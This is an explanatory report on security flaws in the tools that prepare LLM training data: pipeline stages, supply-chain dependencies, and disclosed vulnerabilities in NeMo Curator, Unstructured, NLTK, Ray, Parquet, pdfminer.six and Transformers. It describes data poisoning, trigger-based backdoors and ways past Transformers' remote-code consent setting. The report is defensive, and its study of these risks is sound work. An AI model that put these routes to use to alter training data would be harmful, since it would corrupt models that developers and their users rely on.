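# Security risks in the tools that prepare LLM training data, and how LLMOps practice addresses them

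## How LLM training data is prepared, and how its tools could let someone alter it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to produce text by predicting the next piece of text in a very large body of examples. Developers take most of those examples from the public web, where pages are full of menus and advertisements, come in hundreds of languages, and are often copies of one another. Data preparation turns this material into a clean training corpus, and developers do nearly all of it with software that other people wrote.

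A data-preparation tool is any library, service or script that collects, parses, filters, deduplicates, labels, tokenizes or stores training data. An attacker who takes control of such a tool gains its access to the data and could in principle use it for data poisoning, which means changing training data to change what the trained model does. The resulting model might be worse in general, or it might have a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. How likely a compromised tool is to corrupt the model depends a good deal on what the tool does and what it can access.

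### From 100 million web pages to training tokens

A corpus of 100 million web documents would usually come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of more than 250 billion pages. Common Crawl distributes its crawls as WARC files, which store each web server's full response. Daft, an open-source library for processing large datasets, reads these files directly. One sample file in Daft's documentation holds about 24,000 HTML pages, so at that size the corpus would fill about 4,200 files.

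Anyone can download the archive over HTTPS without an account, and the crawls from 2026 onwards are also open on Hugging Face, a public host for models and datasets. Teams that already work in Amazon's cloud generally read the archive from Amazon's S3 storage service, which requires an Amazon Web Services (AWS) identity because Common Crawl (2022) ended anonymous S3 access. Daft checks environment variables, then shared configuration files, then the role assigned to the machine, and uses the first identity it finds. If that identity can also write to the team's own storage, so can any code running inside the downloader, even though reading a public archive doesn't require write access.

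Text extraction comes next. Trafilatura, a Python package that began as a doctoral project, extracts the main text from raw HTML and drops headers, footers and other boilerplate. Common Crawl also offers ready-made plain text, but *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, rejected it because it still contains bits of menu text, and used Trafilatura on the raw files instead. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) also used Trafilatura on the raw files. This choice matters for security because the team's own machines then parse markup written by strangers.

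The share of documents that survives the later steps varies from project to project. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives counts for the Allen Institute for AI's web pipeline. The institute started with 252.6 billion documents, whose text it had extracted with another library, Resiliparse. It discarded common spam, pages from blocklisted addresses, and pages with an unsuitable length, too many symbols or too much repetition. It then identified each document's language with a small classifier called fastText and kept only those in English. After a final set of sentence-level rules, 38.8 billion documents remained. At the same rate, the 100 million in the example would become 15.4 million.

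Other teams set the filters differently. *FineWeb2* (2025) found that about 40% of documents passed its threshold for English and built a multilingual corpus from the other 60%. For Portuguese, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) ran a second language check with GlotLID. The JoyAI developers fine-tuned language models to score documents on qualities such as factual accuracy and coherence. All these classifiers need a model file as well as the text, so someone who swapped that file could change which documents are kept without editing any of them.

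Deduplication removes more than most readers would expect. The Allen Institute first compared hashes (short fingerprints computed from a document's text) and threw out exact copies, which takes the example from 15.4 million documents to 5.1 million. For near-copies it used MinHash, as do most current pipelines. The method cuts each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words, applies many hash functions to the runs, and keeps the smallest value that each function produces. Two documents agree on any one of these minima with probability *s*, where *s* is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in both. The *MoganBert-TR* team sorts 112 minima into 14 buckets of 8 and flags a pair when all 8 values agree in at least one bucket. The chance of a flag is therefore

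1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴,

or about 77% when *s* is 0.75 and about 5% when *s* is 0.5. A lightly edited copy seldom gets through, then, while a thoroughly reworded one usually does.

MinHash reduces the example to 3.9 million documents. A final pass removes repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, leaving 3.8 million documents and about 14 gigabytes of text. The institute wrote its own tool, Duplodocus, for the exact and near-copy stages. Because deduplication discards three in four documents overall, an attacker who compromised such a tool could drop chosen documents, probably without making the totals look odd.

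Most of this text is never labeled, but teams do label smaller sets, for instance to teach a model to follow instructions. Label Studio is a common platform for this. Its developer, HumanSignal, tells users who store finished annotations in S3 to give the platform write permission there and, optionally, delete permission. The instructions assume that one AWS role covers both the bucket of raw tasks and the bucket of results. According to the Label Studio guide, a team that only reads tasks from S3 can withhold write access. The paid edition can also use temporary credentials instead of long-lived keys.

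Teams also add synthetic text, which another LLM generates to their specifications, using tools such as NVIDIA's *Data Designer*. Data Designer reads the API keys for commercial model services from environment variables. Its preconfigured providers include NVIDIA's own service and OpenAI's, according to NVIDIA's *Default model settings*.

Tokenization then converts the text into whole numbers, each standing for a word or part of a word. At the Allen Institute's ratio of roughly 840 tokens per document, the 3.8 million documents come to about 3.2 billion tokens. A vocabulary file governs the conversion, and the finished model needs the same file when it runs. Finally, the developer stores the dataset, often in a cloud bucket under a versioning system such as lakeFS or DVC, which can save it as an unchangeable snapshot. The developer may still not train on all of the stored documents. Only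 about a third of those in the Allen Institute's finished web pool contributed any text to its 6-trillion-token training mix. At that rate, 1.25 million of the original 100 million documents would contribute text.

| Step | Documents left | Example tool | Reads | Writes | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download | 100 million | Daft | Common Crawl archives | The team's copy of the pages | AWS identity on the S3 route; otherwise none, or an optional token |
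| Text extraction | 100 million | Trafilatura | Raw HTML | The text of every page | None of its own |
| Filtering | 15.4 million | fastText | Text and a model file | Labels that decide what stays | None of its own |
| Deduplication | 3.8 million | Duplodocus | The whole filtered pool | A smaller pool | Access to the pool's storage |
| Labelling | A small sample | Label Studio | Task files | Annotations | AWS role, often with write access |
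| Synthetic generation | New documents | NVIDIA Data Designer | Prompts and source data | New training text | Keys to model services |
| Tokenization | 3.8 million | Hugging Face Tokenizers | Final text and a vocabulary | Token numbers | None of its own |
| Storage | 3.8 million | lakeFS | Every version of the data | New versions | Write access to the underlying store |

The last column understates the exposure because the tools usually run together. Hugging Face's *DataTrove* is a single library that can read, extract, filter, deduplicate, tokenize and write data, and it calls Trafilatura for the extraction. It splits the work into tasks and hands them to workers, each a machine or container that carries out one processing job. With 1,000 tasks, each would handle about four of the example's files, or 100,000 pages. The same pipeline can run on a single computer, on a cluster under the scheduler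 Slurm, or on Ray, a framework for spreading Python programs over many machines.

One of DataTrove's ready-made scripts reads Common Crawl files, extracts and filters their text, and saves the result to S3. Trafilatura, the package that extracts the text, needs no credentials. But Python does not isolate packages running in the same process, so Trafilatura shares memory and environment variables with the code that writes to the bucket. DataTrove is also designed to make documents easy to rewrite. Its example of a custom step is a short function that converts every document to uppercase.

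### Dependencies, flaws and the teams that deal with them

Most Python developers install such tools from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public store for Python packages. One install command fetches a package along with its dependencies, the other packages it needs to run. Those packages have their own dependencies, which are called transitive dependencies. DepScope's *datatrove*, an entry in a third-party package index, lists 72 dependencies for version 0.9.0, counting optional ones, and Trafilatura is among them. DepScope's *trafilatura* lists 22, including lxml, a library for parsing HTML and XML that is a Python wrapper around two older libraries, libxml2 and libxslt. A team that chose DataTrove therefore relies on libxml2, quite possibly without anyone having thought about it.

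The software supply chain is all of this outside code, together with the people and systems that build and deliver it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) measures its size using a plausible stack of 48 open-source projects with documented production use. The projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolved to 11,508 packages. For every line of code in the projects themselves, nearly four more came from transitive dependencies. The stack also covers model training and serving, so a data pipeline alone would be smaller. However, the count is too low for the stack as a whole because it omits the transitive dependencies of C and C++ components.

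A publicly disclosed security flaw normally receives a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates its severity from 0 to 10. The base score describes the flaw in general and doesn't account for where a particular team runs the software, although the same parser bug is much more serious on a worker that holds the key to the corpus than on an isolated laptop. Maintainers fix flaws by publishing new versions. For example, version 6.1.3 of lxml, released on 2 September, corrected a setting that by default let XML files pull in certain outside content (lxml, 2026). Any machine that still had the previous version then had an unpatched flaw, meaning a security fault whose fix has not been installed. The release note does not connect this bug with web pages in a training pipeline. A tampered release is a version of a genuine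 package into which an attacker has put malicious code. Updating promptly fixes an unpatched flaw, but it can also install a tampered release.

The teams and practices meant to handle these risks go by several overlapping names. MLOps is the engineering practice of building, deploying and running machine-learning systems, and LLMOps is the branch for LLMs. DevSecOps builds security checks into the delivery of ordinary software, and MLSecOps does the same for machine learning. Security operations, or SecOps, involves continuously monitoring systems of any kind, detecting intrusions and responding to them. In many organisations, an MLOps or LLMOps team is responsible for the data pipeline, while someone else is responsible for the scanning tools and alarms. Steve Wilson, an executive at the security vendor Exabeam, argues in TechRadar's *Supply chain threats highlight security gaps in LLMs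 and AI* that companies should extend DevSecOps to LLMOps, including by scrubbing training data and securing the pipeline. The article is an opinion column and offers no evidence on how many companies do so.

### OWASP's argument about development-time tools

The AI Exchange of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, makes a fuller case for treating data pipelines separately. Its *Development-time threats* explains that ordinary software developers test with invented data, while real customer records stay in the production system behind stronger defences. Machine-learning developers need real data to train a model, so that data, which is often sensitive, is in the development environment from the start.

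Data-processing libraries, feature-engineering tools and training frameworks run during development, alongside the training data, and many of them never reach the production system. A malicious component among them could read or change that data. Supply-chain management that focuses on what the company ships to customers would miss these components. OWASP concludes that "classic supply chain management may not fully cover AI development environments", and singles out notebooks and MLOps tooling. A notebook is an interactive document in which a data scientist writes and runs code one piece at a time and sees the results. OWASP does not explain why notebooks are hard to cover, but one reason seems to be that users can install a new package by typing a line into the document, without going through a build system or reviewer.

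OWASP maps its advice onto existing security standards and finds that many of their controls, such as monitoring and supplier management, apply without much change. A company mostly has to add training data, model parameters and the development environment to the list of things it protects. This arguably widens the scope of existing security work without requiring a new discipline, though OWASP finds that the standard supplier controls don't cover data provenance, a record of where data came from and what has been done to it. In a separate document, *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, OWASP also rates outdated components as a greater risk when developers use them to build or fine-tune a model.

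This is threat analysis, a way of working out what an attacker could do given how the parts fit together. It doesn't require a record of anyone having done it, so it doesn't show how often such attacks happen. OWASP gives no frequencies for its threats, and the length of its list is not a measure of danger.

### Three ways in

An attacker can reach the data through a malicious input file. Because the crawler collects whatever people publish, in principle the attacker only has to put up a web page, or upload a dataset, that triggers an unpatched flaw when a worker parses it. The attacker needs no account with the victim and no contact with the software's developers. However, the flaw must be present in the installed version, be exposed by the way the pipeline calls the library, and do more than crash the process. The file must also reach the pipeline. All 252.6 billion documents in the Allen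 Institute's pool went through text extraction before any quality filter could remove them, which favours the attacker because the parser is the component most exposed to hostile markup.

In a tampered release, the malicious code arrives with the tool itself and runs for everyone who installs that version, even if their data is harmless. To publish one, an attacker has to take over a maintainer's account or the automated system that builds and publishes the package. Cesarano and Monperrus stress that such build systems often hold credentials for package stores, model stores and production clusters at once. They add that a compromised build system can attach a valid signature to malicious output, since the signature shows only that the legitimate system produced the file. The tampered package can also be a dependency that the victim did not choose. For instance, Data Designer depended until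 its version 0.5.4 on LiteLLM, a library for calling many model services through one interface. Attackers published a tampered release of LiteLLM in March 2026.

An attacker who has stolen credentials or found a service left open to the internet does not need to exploit a software flaw. Someone with a valid write key can alter a storage bucket from anywhere, because the storage service treats the request as if it came from the owner. An exposed Ray cluster or labelling server may accept jobs or edits from anyone who connects. OWASP's supply-chain entry mentions attacks on Ray servers alongside a vulnerable Python library and a compromised PyTorch dependency. It is still useful to distinguish unauthorised access from software flaws, because patching can fix a parser bug but not a stolen key, which has to be revoked.

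One route can lead to another. The tampered LiteLLM release collected cloud credentials, so a compromised package gave attackers a second way in. Poisoning can also happen without an intrusion, because anyone can publish misleading pages and wait for a crawler to collect them. This attack relies on the openness of the web, so a fully patched pipeline whose tools all work as intended would still be exposed to it.

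### Four conditions for harm to a model

Getting in is only the beginning. For a compromised data-preparation tool to corrupt a model, four things have to be true:

1. The attacker's code runs, or the attacker gains equivalent control through a credential or an exposed service.
2. It can write to the data.
3. The change survives the filters and checks that follow.
4. Training on the changed data alters the model's behaviour.

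The probability of harm is the probability that the first condition is met, multiplied by the probability of each later condition given those before it. Many intrusions will meet only the first condition, because the attacker wanted passwords or free computing power. Such a theft can badly damage a company without changing its models.

An attacker can alter the data with less write access than the credentials in the table suggest. Code inside the storage step needs permission to change the bucket, but code inside Trafilatura does not, because the rest of the pipeline treats the text it returns as the document and the legitimate writer saves it. Read-only access to the raw files therefore offers no protection against a compromised extractor, though it does help against someone who has only stolen the downloader's key.

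Whether a change survives depends heavily on where in the pipeline it is made. Text that an attacker inserts at extraction still has to pass every filter, and in the example fewer than 4 in 100 documents reach the final pool. That figure is an average over the whole web, including spam, so a passage written to pass the filters should do much better. Inserting the same passage a thousand times would achieve little, because deduplication would remove the extra copies. After deduplication, however, the Allen Institute deliberately repeats documents that its classifier scores highly, so a well-written forgery could end up with more weight than an ordinary page. A change to the token files is made after the text filters have run, when a person cannot read the data without decoding it. A checksum can reveal the change only if someone computed it beforehand, because one computed afterwards will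 match the altered file.

Only experiments can show whether training on the altered data changes a model's behaviour. A few altered documents among 3.8 million might have no measurable effect, or they might teach the model a response to some phrase that occurs nowhere else. In an example from OWASP, an attacker relabels pictures of houses as fighter planes. An ordinary test set would probably reveal this. If the attacker relabels only houses with a white cross on the door, the tests are likely to contain no such house, and the model will pass them.

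## Flaws found in data-preparation tools

Security researchers and vendors have disclosed several flaws in data-preparation tools that could let an attacker run code on a machine that handles the data, or gain equivalent control. In most of these flaws, the tool takes a value, such as a file name or web address, from a file that a stranger could have written and uses it without checking it.

Each of these flaws has an entry in the CVE catalogue, which the nonprofit MITRE runs. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds an assessment to many entries, including whether it has seen evidence of exploitation. An entry is good evidence that certain versions could be attacked, but weaker evidence of whether anyone attacked them, partly because CISA sometimes makes its assessment within hours of publication and may not revisit it.

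### Code injection in NeMo Curator

NeMo Curator is NVIDIA's library for preparing training data at scale. The *Release Notes for NeMo Curator 26.09* describe functions for reading Common Crawl archives, identifying languages, removing duplicates and writing the result as Parquet, a file format that stores tables column by column. The library can therefore handle most of the steps from raw crawl to finished corpus.

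In August 2025 NVIDIA disclosed that a malicious file could cause code injection in Curator, making the program run attacker-supplied input as code. The catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23307* (2025), covers every version before 25.07 on Windows, Linux and macOS, and gives a severity score of 7.8. The Python package is numbered separately, and its first fixed version is 0.9.0, according to Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting nemo-curator package* (2025), so a team checking its installed packages would need to compare against that number instead of 25.07.

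The entry doesn't identify the faulty function or the type of file, so it's unclear who could exploit the flaw. If a page inside a Common Crawl archive could trigger it, anyone with a website could attack a Curator pipeline, but if only a configuration file could, the attacker would need access to the team's own files. NVIDIA scored the flaw as a local attack by someone with a basic account on the machine, which suggests that the attacker needs some access already. On a shared system, many people have such an account. NSCC's *Security Notice* gave users of Singapore's national supercomputers until 8 October 2025 to upgrade Curator.

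NVIDIA lists four possible consequences: code execution, escalation of privileges, information disclosure and data tampering. The last doesn't refer specifically to training data, but an attacker who got code running in Curator would almost automatically be able to alter that data. The injected code would run with Curator's own permissions, which must include write access to the corpus.

CISA recorded no exploitation, which in its scheme means it had seen no evidence of attacks and no public demonstration code. But it made this assessment less than ten hours after the entry appeared, and the assessment's date has not changed since.

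### Files written to the wrong place

Unstructured is an open-source library that extracts text from PDFs, emails, Word documents and other files. Companies often use it to make their documents searchable for an AI assistant, but training a model on those documents would require the same extraction. *DESTRUCTURED* (Attias, 2026), a report for the security company Cyera, explains how one Outlook email could overwrite files on the machine that processed it.

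When Unstructured reads an Outlook message file, it extracts the message text, then saves each attachment in a temporary folder to identify its type and extract its text. The library built the path for each saved attachment by joining the folder's name to the attachment's original file name. The sender chooses that name and can include symbols that tell an operating system to move up to the parent folder, so the path could lead out of the temporary folder to any place where the process had permission to write. Security specialists call this path traversal. Because the attachment also supplied the new file's contents, the sender controlled both what the library wrote and where.

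Attias notes that an attacker who can write any file can almost always run code too, for instance by replacing a startup script or the list of keys accepted for login. An attacker interested in the training data might not need to run code, because the same flaw could replace a file of stored text. However, the attacker would have to know the file's location and would replace the whole file at once. The attacker also couldn't reach a corpus in a cloud bucket unless the machine had mounted the bucket as a folder.

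MITRE's CVE entry, *Unstructured has Path Traversal via Malicious MSG Attachment* (2026), covers all versions before 0.18.18 and gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8. CISA recorded no exploitation on the day the entry appeared. Unstructured had released a fix on 7 November 2025, nine days after Attias reported the flaw, but held back the CVE entry while large customers who run their own copies upgraded. It published the entry in early February 2026, after Attias, concerned about other users, announced a plan to publish anyway. The fix was therefore public for nearly three months during which a scanner that compares installed versions with the CVE catalogue would have missed the flaw.

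A team can depend on Unstructured indirectly, because LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building LLM applications, call it through their own functions. Attias says that 87% of Fortune 1000 companies use Unstructured, but the report gives no source. The figure also covers all users of the product, while the flaw affects only systems that process Outlook files from people they don't trust.

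The Natural Language Toolkit (NLTK), a Python library that pipelines use for jobs such as splitting text into sentences and words, had a related flaw in how it handled downloaded data. NLTK's code comes from PyPI, but its downloader fetches word lists, sample texts and small language models separately. The downloader unpacked these packages without checking their contents or the paths inside them. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-14009*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, a malicious package could include Python files that would run when a program later imported them. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10.0 in OSV's *CVE-2025-14009* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-96* lists 3.9.3 as the fixed version. Red Hat listed several container images from its OpenShift AI platform as affected, so customers could have received the faulty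 downloader as part of a larger product.

Corgea, a security company, describes two more flaws that remained after NLTK 3.9.3. They affect versions up to 3.9.4, and NLTK disclosed them in August 2026. The downloader wrote a package to disk, and could start unpacking it, before comparing its checksum with the expected value. It also let packages share folders without checking that each one wrote only to its own part. A package labelled as one language model could therefore replace a different model that was already installed, and programs would load the replacement without warning.

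To exploit either flaw, an attacker would have to control the downloaded files, for example through a compromised mirror or a proxy that intercepts traffic. Even without running any code, the attacker could change which documents a quality filter keeps, such as by supplying a tampered model that miscounts sentences. Corgea rates both flaws as high severity and mentions no attacks. In the 3.10 series, NLTK checks the file before installing it and rejects anything that would go outside the package's own folder.

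### Requests sent from inside the network

Unstructured can also fetch a web page if the calling program gives it an address. Until version 0.24.0, it didn't check where the address led. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-71428* (2026), an attacker who controlled the address could make the machine send requests to internal services that outsiders can't reach. This flaw is called server-side request forgery. One likely target is the cloud metadata endpoint, an internal address where a cloud machine gets its temporary credentials. The library would parse the response and return it as the text of a document.

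The library followed redirects, so a harmless-looking public page could forward the request to an internal address even if the page's own address had been checked in advance.

How much the attacker gains depends on who sees the output. In a service where users submit links and read the extracted text, the attacker could read the credentials directly. In a batch pipeline, the credentials would end up in the corpus without the attacker seeing them. A team that downloads pages with another tool and gives Unstructured only the saved files does not run the faulty code.

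The flaw was present from version 0.4.7, which *CVE-2026-71428*, by the security company SecureLayer7, dates to February 2023, so it went unfixed for about three and a half years. Its severity score is 9.3. vuln.today's *Unstructured*, a listing of known flaws, showed no public exploit as of its August 2026 assessment, but SecureLayer7 has a working demonstration.

A flaw in the Java library for Parquet similarly lets a file determine where a request goes. Teams can encrypt Parquet files and keep the keys on a separate server, whose address can be stored in the file. Apache, the foundation that maintains the library, warns that in versions 1.12 to 1.18 a program reading a file could send its access token to an address chosen by an attacker (CVE-2026-73334). This happens only if the team has neither set the address itself nor written its key-server client to check it. Apache had not released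 a fix when it last updated the advisory, on 9 September 2026, but expected to include one in version 1.19.

### Unsafe deserialization

Deserialization means rebuilding a program's objects from a file. Python's standard format for this, pickle, can contain instructions to call functions, which Python carries out as it rebuilds the objects. Loading a stranger's pickle file therefore amounts to running the stranger's program. Most data engineers know this and avoid such files, but people reasonably treat Parquet tables and PDFs as plain data. The flaws in this group arise when a library passes part of an ordinary data file to pickle or a similar mechanism without the user knowing.

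PyArrow, a widely used Python library for reading Parquet, had a flaw of this kind (CVE-2023-47248) in versions 0.14.0 to 14.0.0. According to Apache, programs that read Parquet files or related Arrow formats from untrusted sources were vulnerable. Apache fixed it in version 14.0.1, in 2023.

Ray Data, the part of the Ray framework that processes datasets, later created a similar problem for PyArrow users. It registers its own column types with PyArrow so that tables can hold arrays of numbers. When PyArrow read a Parquet file containing one of these columns, it passed the column's description to Ray, which passed those bytes to cloudpickle, an extended version of pickle. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41486* (2026) notes that the attacker's code would run while PyArrow was still reading the schema, the list of columns and their types. PyArrow would not yet have read any rows, so a filter that inspects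 documents would run too late to stop the attack.

The attacker needed only a way to put a file where the pipeline would read it, not an account on the cluster. The registration applied to the whole Python process, so an ordinary call to pandas, the standard Python library for tables, was exposed too, according to the Ray developers' advisory in GCVE's *GHSA-mw35-8rx3-xf9r* (2026). But the file had to contain one of Ray's own column types, so an attack would have to target Ray users specifically.

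The Ray developers fixed a flaw like this one in May 2024, then reintroduced the same weakness in July 2025 in the code that replaced the old column types. Version 2.55.0 turned the cloudpickle step off by default but did not change Ray's reader for WebDataset, a format that packs training samples into archive files. GitLab's *CVE-2026-57516* (2026) describes how that reader's default settings unpickled any sample with a certain file extension. This second flaw scores 8.8 and affects every version before 2.56.0.

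GitLab lists the Parquet flaw as affecting Ray versions from 2.49.0, while MITRE's *Ray* (2026) starts at 2.54.0, so a team relying on MITRE's official entry could wrongly conclude that five earlier release lines were safe. CISA recorded no exploitation as of 12 May 2026. These flaws also matter to Curator users, because Curator switched to Ray in version 25.09, according to NVIDIA's *NeMo Curator Release Notes*. Whether a Curator pipeline was vulnerable depends on its Ray version and the files it read.

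The same kind of error occurred in Apache's Java library for Parquet, which has a module that reads a schema in another format, Avro, from the file's metadata. In versions up to 1.15.0, a malicious schema could run code. *CVE-2025-30065* (2025), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 10.0 for this flaw under CVSS 4.0 and 9.8 under the older CVSS 3. Apache's first fix, in 1.15.1, limited the schema to Java classes from a list of trusted packages. The default list still included classes that an attacker could misuse, so Apache released 1.15.2. The remaining flaw scores 7.1 in OSV's *CVE-2025-46762* (2025) and affects only programs that deliberately use one of two data representations, out of the three the module offers.

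A flaw in pdfminer.six, a Python library that extracts text from PDFs, combines unsafe deserialization with an unchecked file path. PDFs often store text as numeric codes, and pdfminer.six comes with tables for converting them to characters. It keeps these tables as compressed pickle files in its own folder. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-64512* (2025), a PDF could name a different folder and file, and the library would load the pickle it found there. An attacker would therefore have to put both the PDF and a malicious pickle somewhere the machine could read. A pipeline that saves everything it downloads to one shared disk might save both files where the library can read them.

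releasealert.dev's *CVE-2025-64512* gives this flaw a score of 8.6. The developers released a fix on 7 November 2025, but it was incomplete. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-70559*, someone who could place a malicious pickle where the program would look for it could still run code. A second fix followed on 30 December. GitLab scores the remaining flaw at 7.8.

The Apache and GitLab advisories mention no attacks that used these deserialization flaws, but attackers did exploit flaws in a dataset-processing system at Hugging Face in July 2026. Ray, Parquet and pdfminer.six each needed repeated fixes because their developers closed the reported attack route but left a related one open. Installing a patch therefore gave users less protection than it seemed to.

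### Bypassed consent to remote code

Some quality filters, like those the JoyAI developers used, are themselves language models. A team would typically load one with Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library. Some models come with their own Python code, which Transformers is supposed to run only if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. The setting is off by default, and many organisations assume that while it is off, loading a model won't run someone else's code.

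Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* shows how a model could bypass the consent setting. Transformers copied every field in a model's configuration file into the model's settings, including fields intended only for the library's internal use. One internal field selected the code for the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates words to one another. Transformers can download faster versions of this code from Hugging Face. If the field named a repository there, the library downloaded a Python package from that repository and imported it, which runs the package's code. The library did not check the consent setting at any point.

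The attack worked only if the user had installed an optional package called `kernels`, which is common on machines with graphics processors. Pluto Security found the vulnerable path in versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, but MITRE's CVE entry, *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0. Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, ten days after the report, but the CVE entry did not appear until 24 May. The fix blocks two internal fields and requires consent for attention code from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields, since a list of forbidden ones works only if the developers thought of every dangerous field.

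Some models supply their own code for generating text. *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, describes a later flaw in Transformers, which downloaded this code to a local cache before asking the user for consent. If the user refused, the library did not run the code, but the file stayed on the disk. When the user later loaded a model they trusted, the library might run the old file from the cache. A pipeline in which many workers share one cache would be more exposed than a single laptop.

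The first version of the notice, on 1 September 2026, listed versions 4.49.0–5.8.1 as affected, with no patch available. On 24 September, CERT/CC corrected the range to 4.57.0–5.16.1, with a fix in 5.17.0. A team that read only the original notice and moved to version 5.9 would have wrongly believed it was safe. OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 7.8.

OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* describes another case, in which LightGlue, a type of model, read the consent setting from its own configuration file and used it when loading its parts, even if the user had explicitly refused consent. ZeroPath, a security company, counts at least four ways around the consent setting in Hugging Face's libraries, two of them in Diffusers, an image-generation library. It traces all four to a check placed where untrusted configuration data could override it.

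An attacker would have to get the team to load a malicious model to use any of these flaws against a data pipeline. Teams generally choose quality filters from publishers they recognise and keep using the same ones, so the attacker might first have to take over a trusted publisher's account. If the team loaded the malicious model, the attacker's code would run in the process that selects documents for the corpus.

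### Why a severity score does not measure the risk to training data

The Curator flaw and Unstructured's file overwrite both begin with a malicious file, and both can end with the attacker in control of the process. Yet one scores 7.8 and the other 9.8. In version 3.1 of CVSS, the base score for flaws like these is the sum of an exploitability part and an impact part, rounded up to one decimal place. The impact part is

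6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)],

where *C*, *I* and *A* represent the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Integrity here means that nobody has made unauthorised changes. Each value is 0.56 for a high loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none. Both flaws have a high rating on all three, so both have an impact of 5.873. Their exploitability differs: 1.835 for Curator and 3.887 for Unstructured. NVIDIA assumed an attacker with an account on the machine, whereas the Unstructured entry assumes that anyone on the network could attack. The gap of two points therefore comes entirely from assumptions about how the malicious file arrives.

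The formula also gives integrity no special weight. A flaw that only let an attacker read files would score the same as one that only let an attacker change them. Either would score 7.5 if anyone on the network could exploit it without help. Reading a training corpus made from public web pages does little harm, so the main risk is that an attacker changes it. CVSS lets a team raise the weight of integrity for its own systems, but this would not change the Curator flaw's score, because its impact is already at the formula's maximum.

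Quite different flaws can also get identical scores. The Transformers flaw that saves refused code to disk has the same ratings as the Curator flaw, even though the saved code does nothing unless a later step runs it. Scorers also disagree about the same flaw. GitLab gives Ray's Parquet flaw 9.6 under CVSS 3.1, while the official entry gives it 8.9 under version 4.0. Pluto Security submitted its Transformers flaw at 9.6, and Hugging Face reduced it to 7.8. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-113* (2026) lists PyArrow under a memory flaw that scores 7.0, but Apache says that the faulty function isn't available from Python. A scanner could therefore flag a library that the flaw can't affect.

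The risk to training data depends mainly on what the vulnerable process is allowed to write and what an attacker could obtain through it.

| Flaw | Score | Integrity loss | How an attacker could alter training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Curator, code injection | 7.8 | High | Run code in the process that writes the corpus |
| Unstructured, file overwrite | 9.8 | High | Replace a data file within reach, or run code |
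| Unstructured, server-side request | 9.3 | Low | Steal a credential that has write access |
| Ray Data, Parquet files | 8.9 or 9.6 | High | Run code in a worker that is reading the data |
| Transformers, refused code saved to disk | 7.8 | High | Wait for a later model load to run the saved code |

The server-side request flaw has a low integrity rating because the request itself changes little, but that rating can be misleading. If the machine's credentials can write to the team's storage bucket, an attacker who reads them can alter the whole corpus from elsewhere. The attacker can't use them to reach the team's data if they only allow reading a public archive.

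Permissions matter just as much for flaws that let an attacker run code. If a worker starts afresh for each batch of documents and can write only its own output, an attacker using Unstructured's flaw, rated 9.8, would be able to change only the text of that batch. Curator's flaw is rated 7.8, but an attacker could use it to change the entire corpus if the machine running Curator can write to all of it.

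## How common the flaws are and how long they stay unpatched

Advisories describe flaws one at a time, so they can't show how many data-preparation tools have them or how many teams still run the faulty versions. Several research groups have counted flaws across many AI projects, but only a small share were in data-preparation tools, partly because the researchers mostly studied other kinds of software.

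### Counts across AI projects

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, classified 529 flaws in 75 LLM projects. They searched GitHub for terms such as "LLM" and "GPT", kept the popular, active projects, and collected flaws reported between January 2023 and October 2024. Their sources were the CVE catalogue, GitHub's advisories, reports from four security companies, and huntr, a site that pays researchers to find flaws in AI software. Removing duplicates left 597 candidates, which they read and labelled by hand.

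Of the 529 flaws kept in the study, 8 (1.5%) were in data pipelines. Another 29 were in data indexing tools and vector databases, which mainly prepare documents for search, not for training. Training frameworks had 67, logging and LLMOps tools had 124, and user-facing applications had 210. The remaining 91 were in seven other stages, such as model serving.

These figures don't show that data pipelines are safer. Two thirds of the candidates came from huntr, so the count depends heavily on which projects its contributors chose to examine. The GitHub search would also have missed much of the software in a data pipeline, because general libraries such as lxml and PyArrow aren't described as LLM projects, even when they handle every document in a corpus. A few projects also dominate the totals. MLflow, which tracks machine-learning experiments, and lunary, an LLMOps platform, had 44 flaws each.

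Some of the LLMOps flaws threatened stored data directly. In lunary, a user from one organisation could create, edit or delete prompts in another organisation's datasets by changing or leaving out an identifier in a request. The attacker needed an account but didn't have to run code on the server.

The causes are similar to those of the flaws in Unstructured, NLTK and Ray. Path traversal accounts for 130 of the 529, nearly a quarter, while unsafe deserialization accounts for 27 and server-side request forgery for 25. Wang and colleagues classify all three as mishandling of resources such as files and connections, a broader category that makes up 45.7% of the total. Injection flaws make up 25.1%, and faulty access control 12.3%.

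Fixes were available for only 300 of the flaws. At least 24 of those fixes didn't work, which led to 34 further flaws. MLflow, for instance, had a check meant to keep file paths inside a permitted folder, but attackers could get past it by encoding the characters that lead out of the folder. The patched code decoded some paths twice, so attackers could still get past the check by encoding those characters twice. The real number of failed fixes is probably higher than 24, because a faulty fix can go unnoticed until someone finds a way around it.

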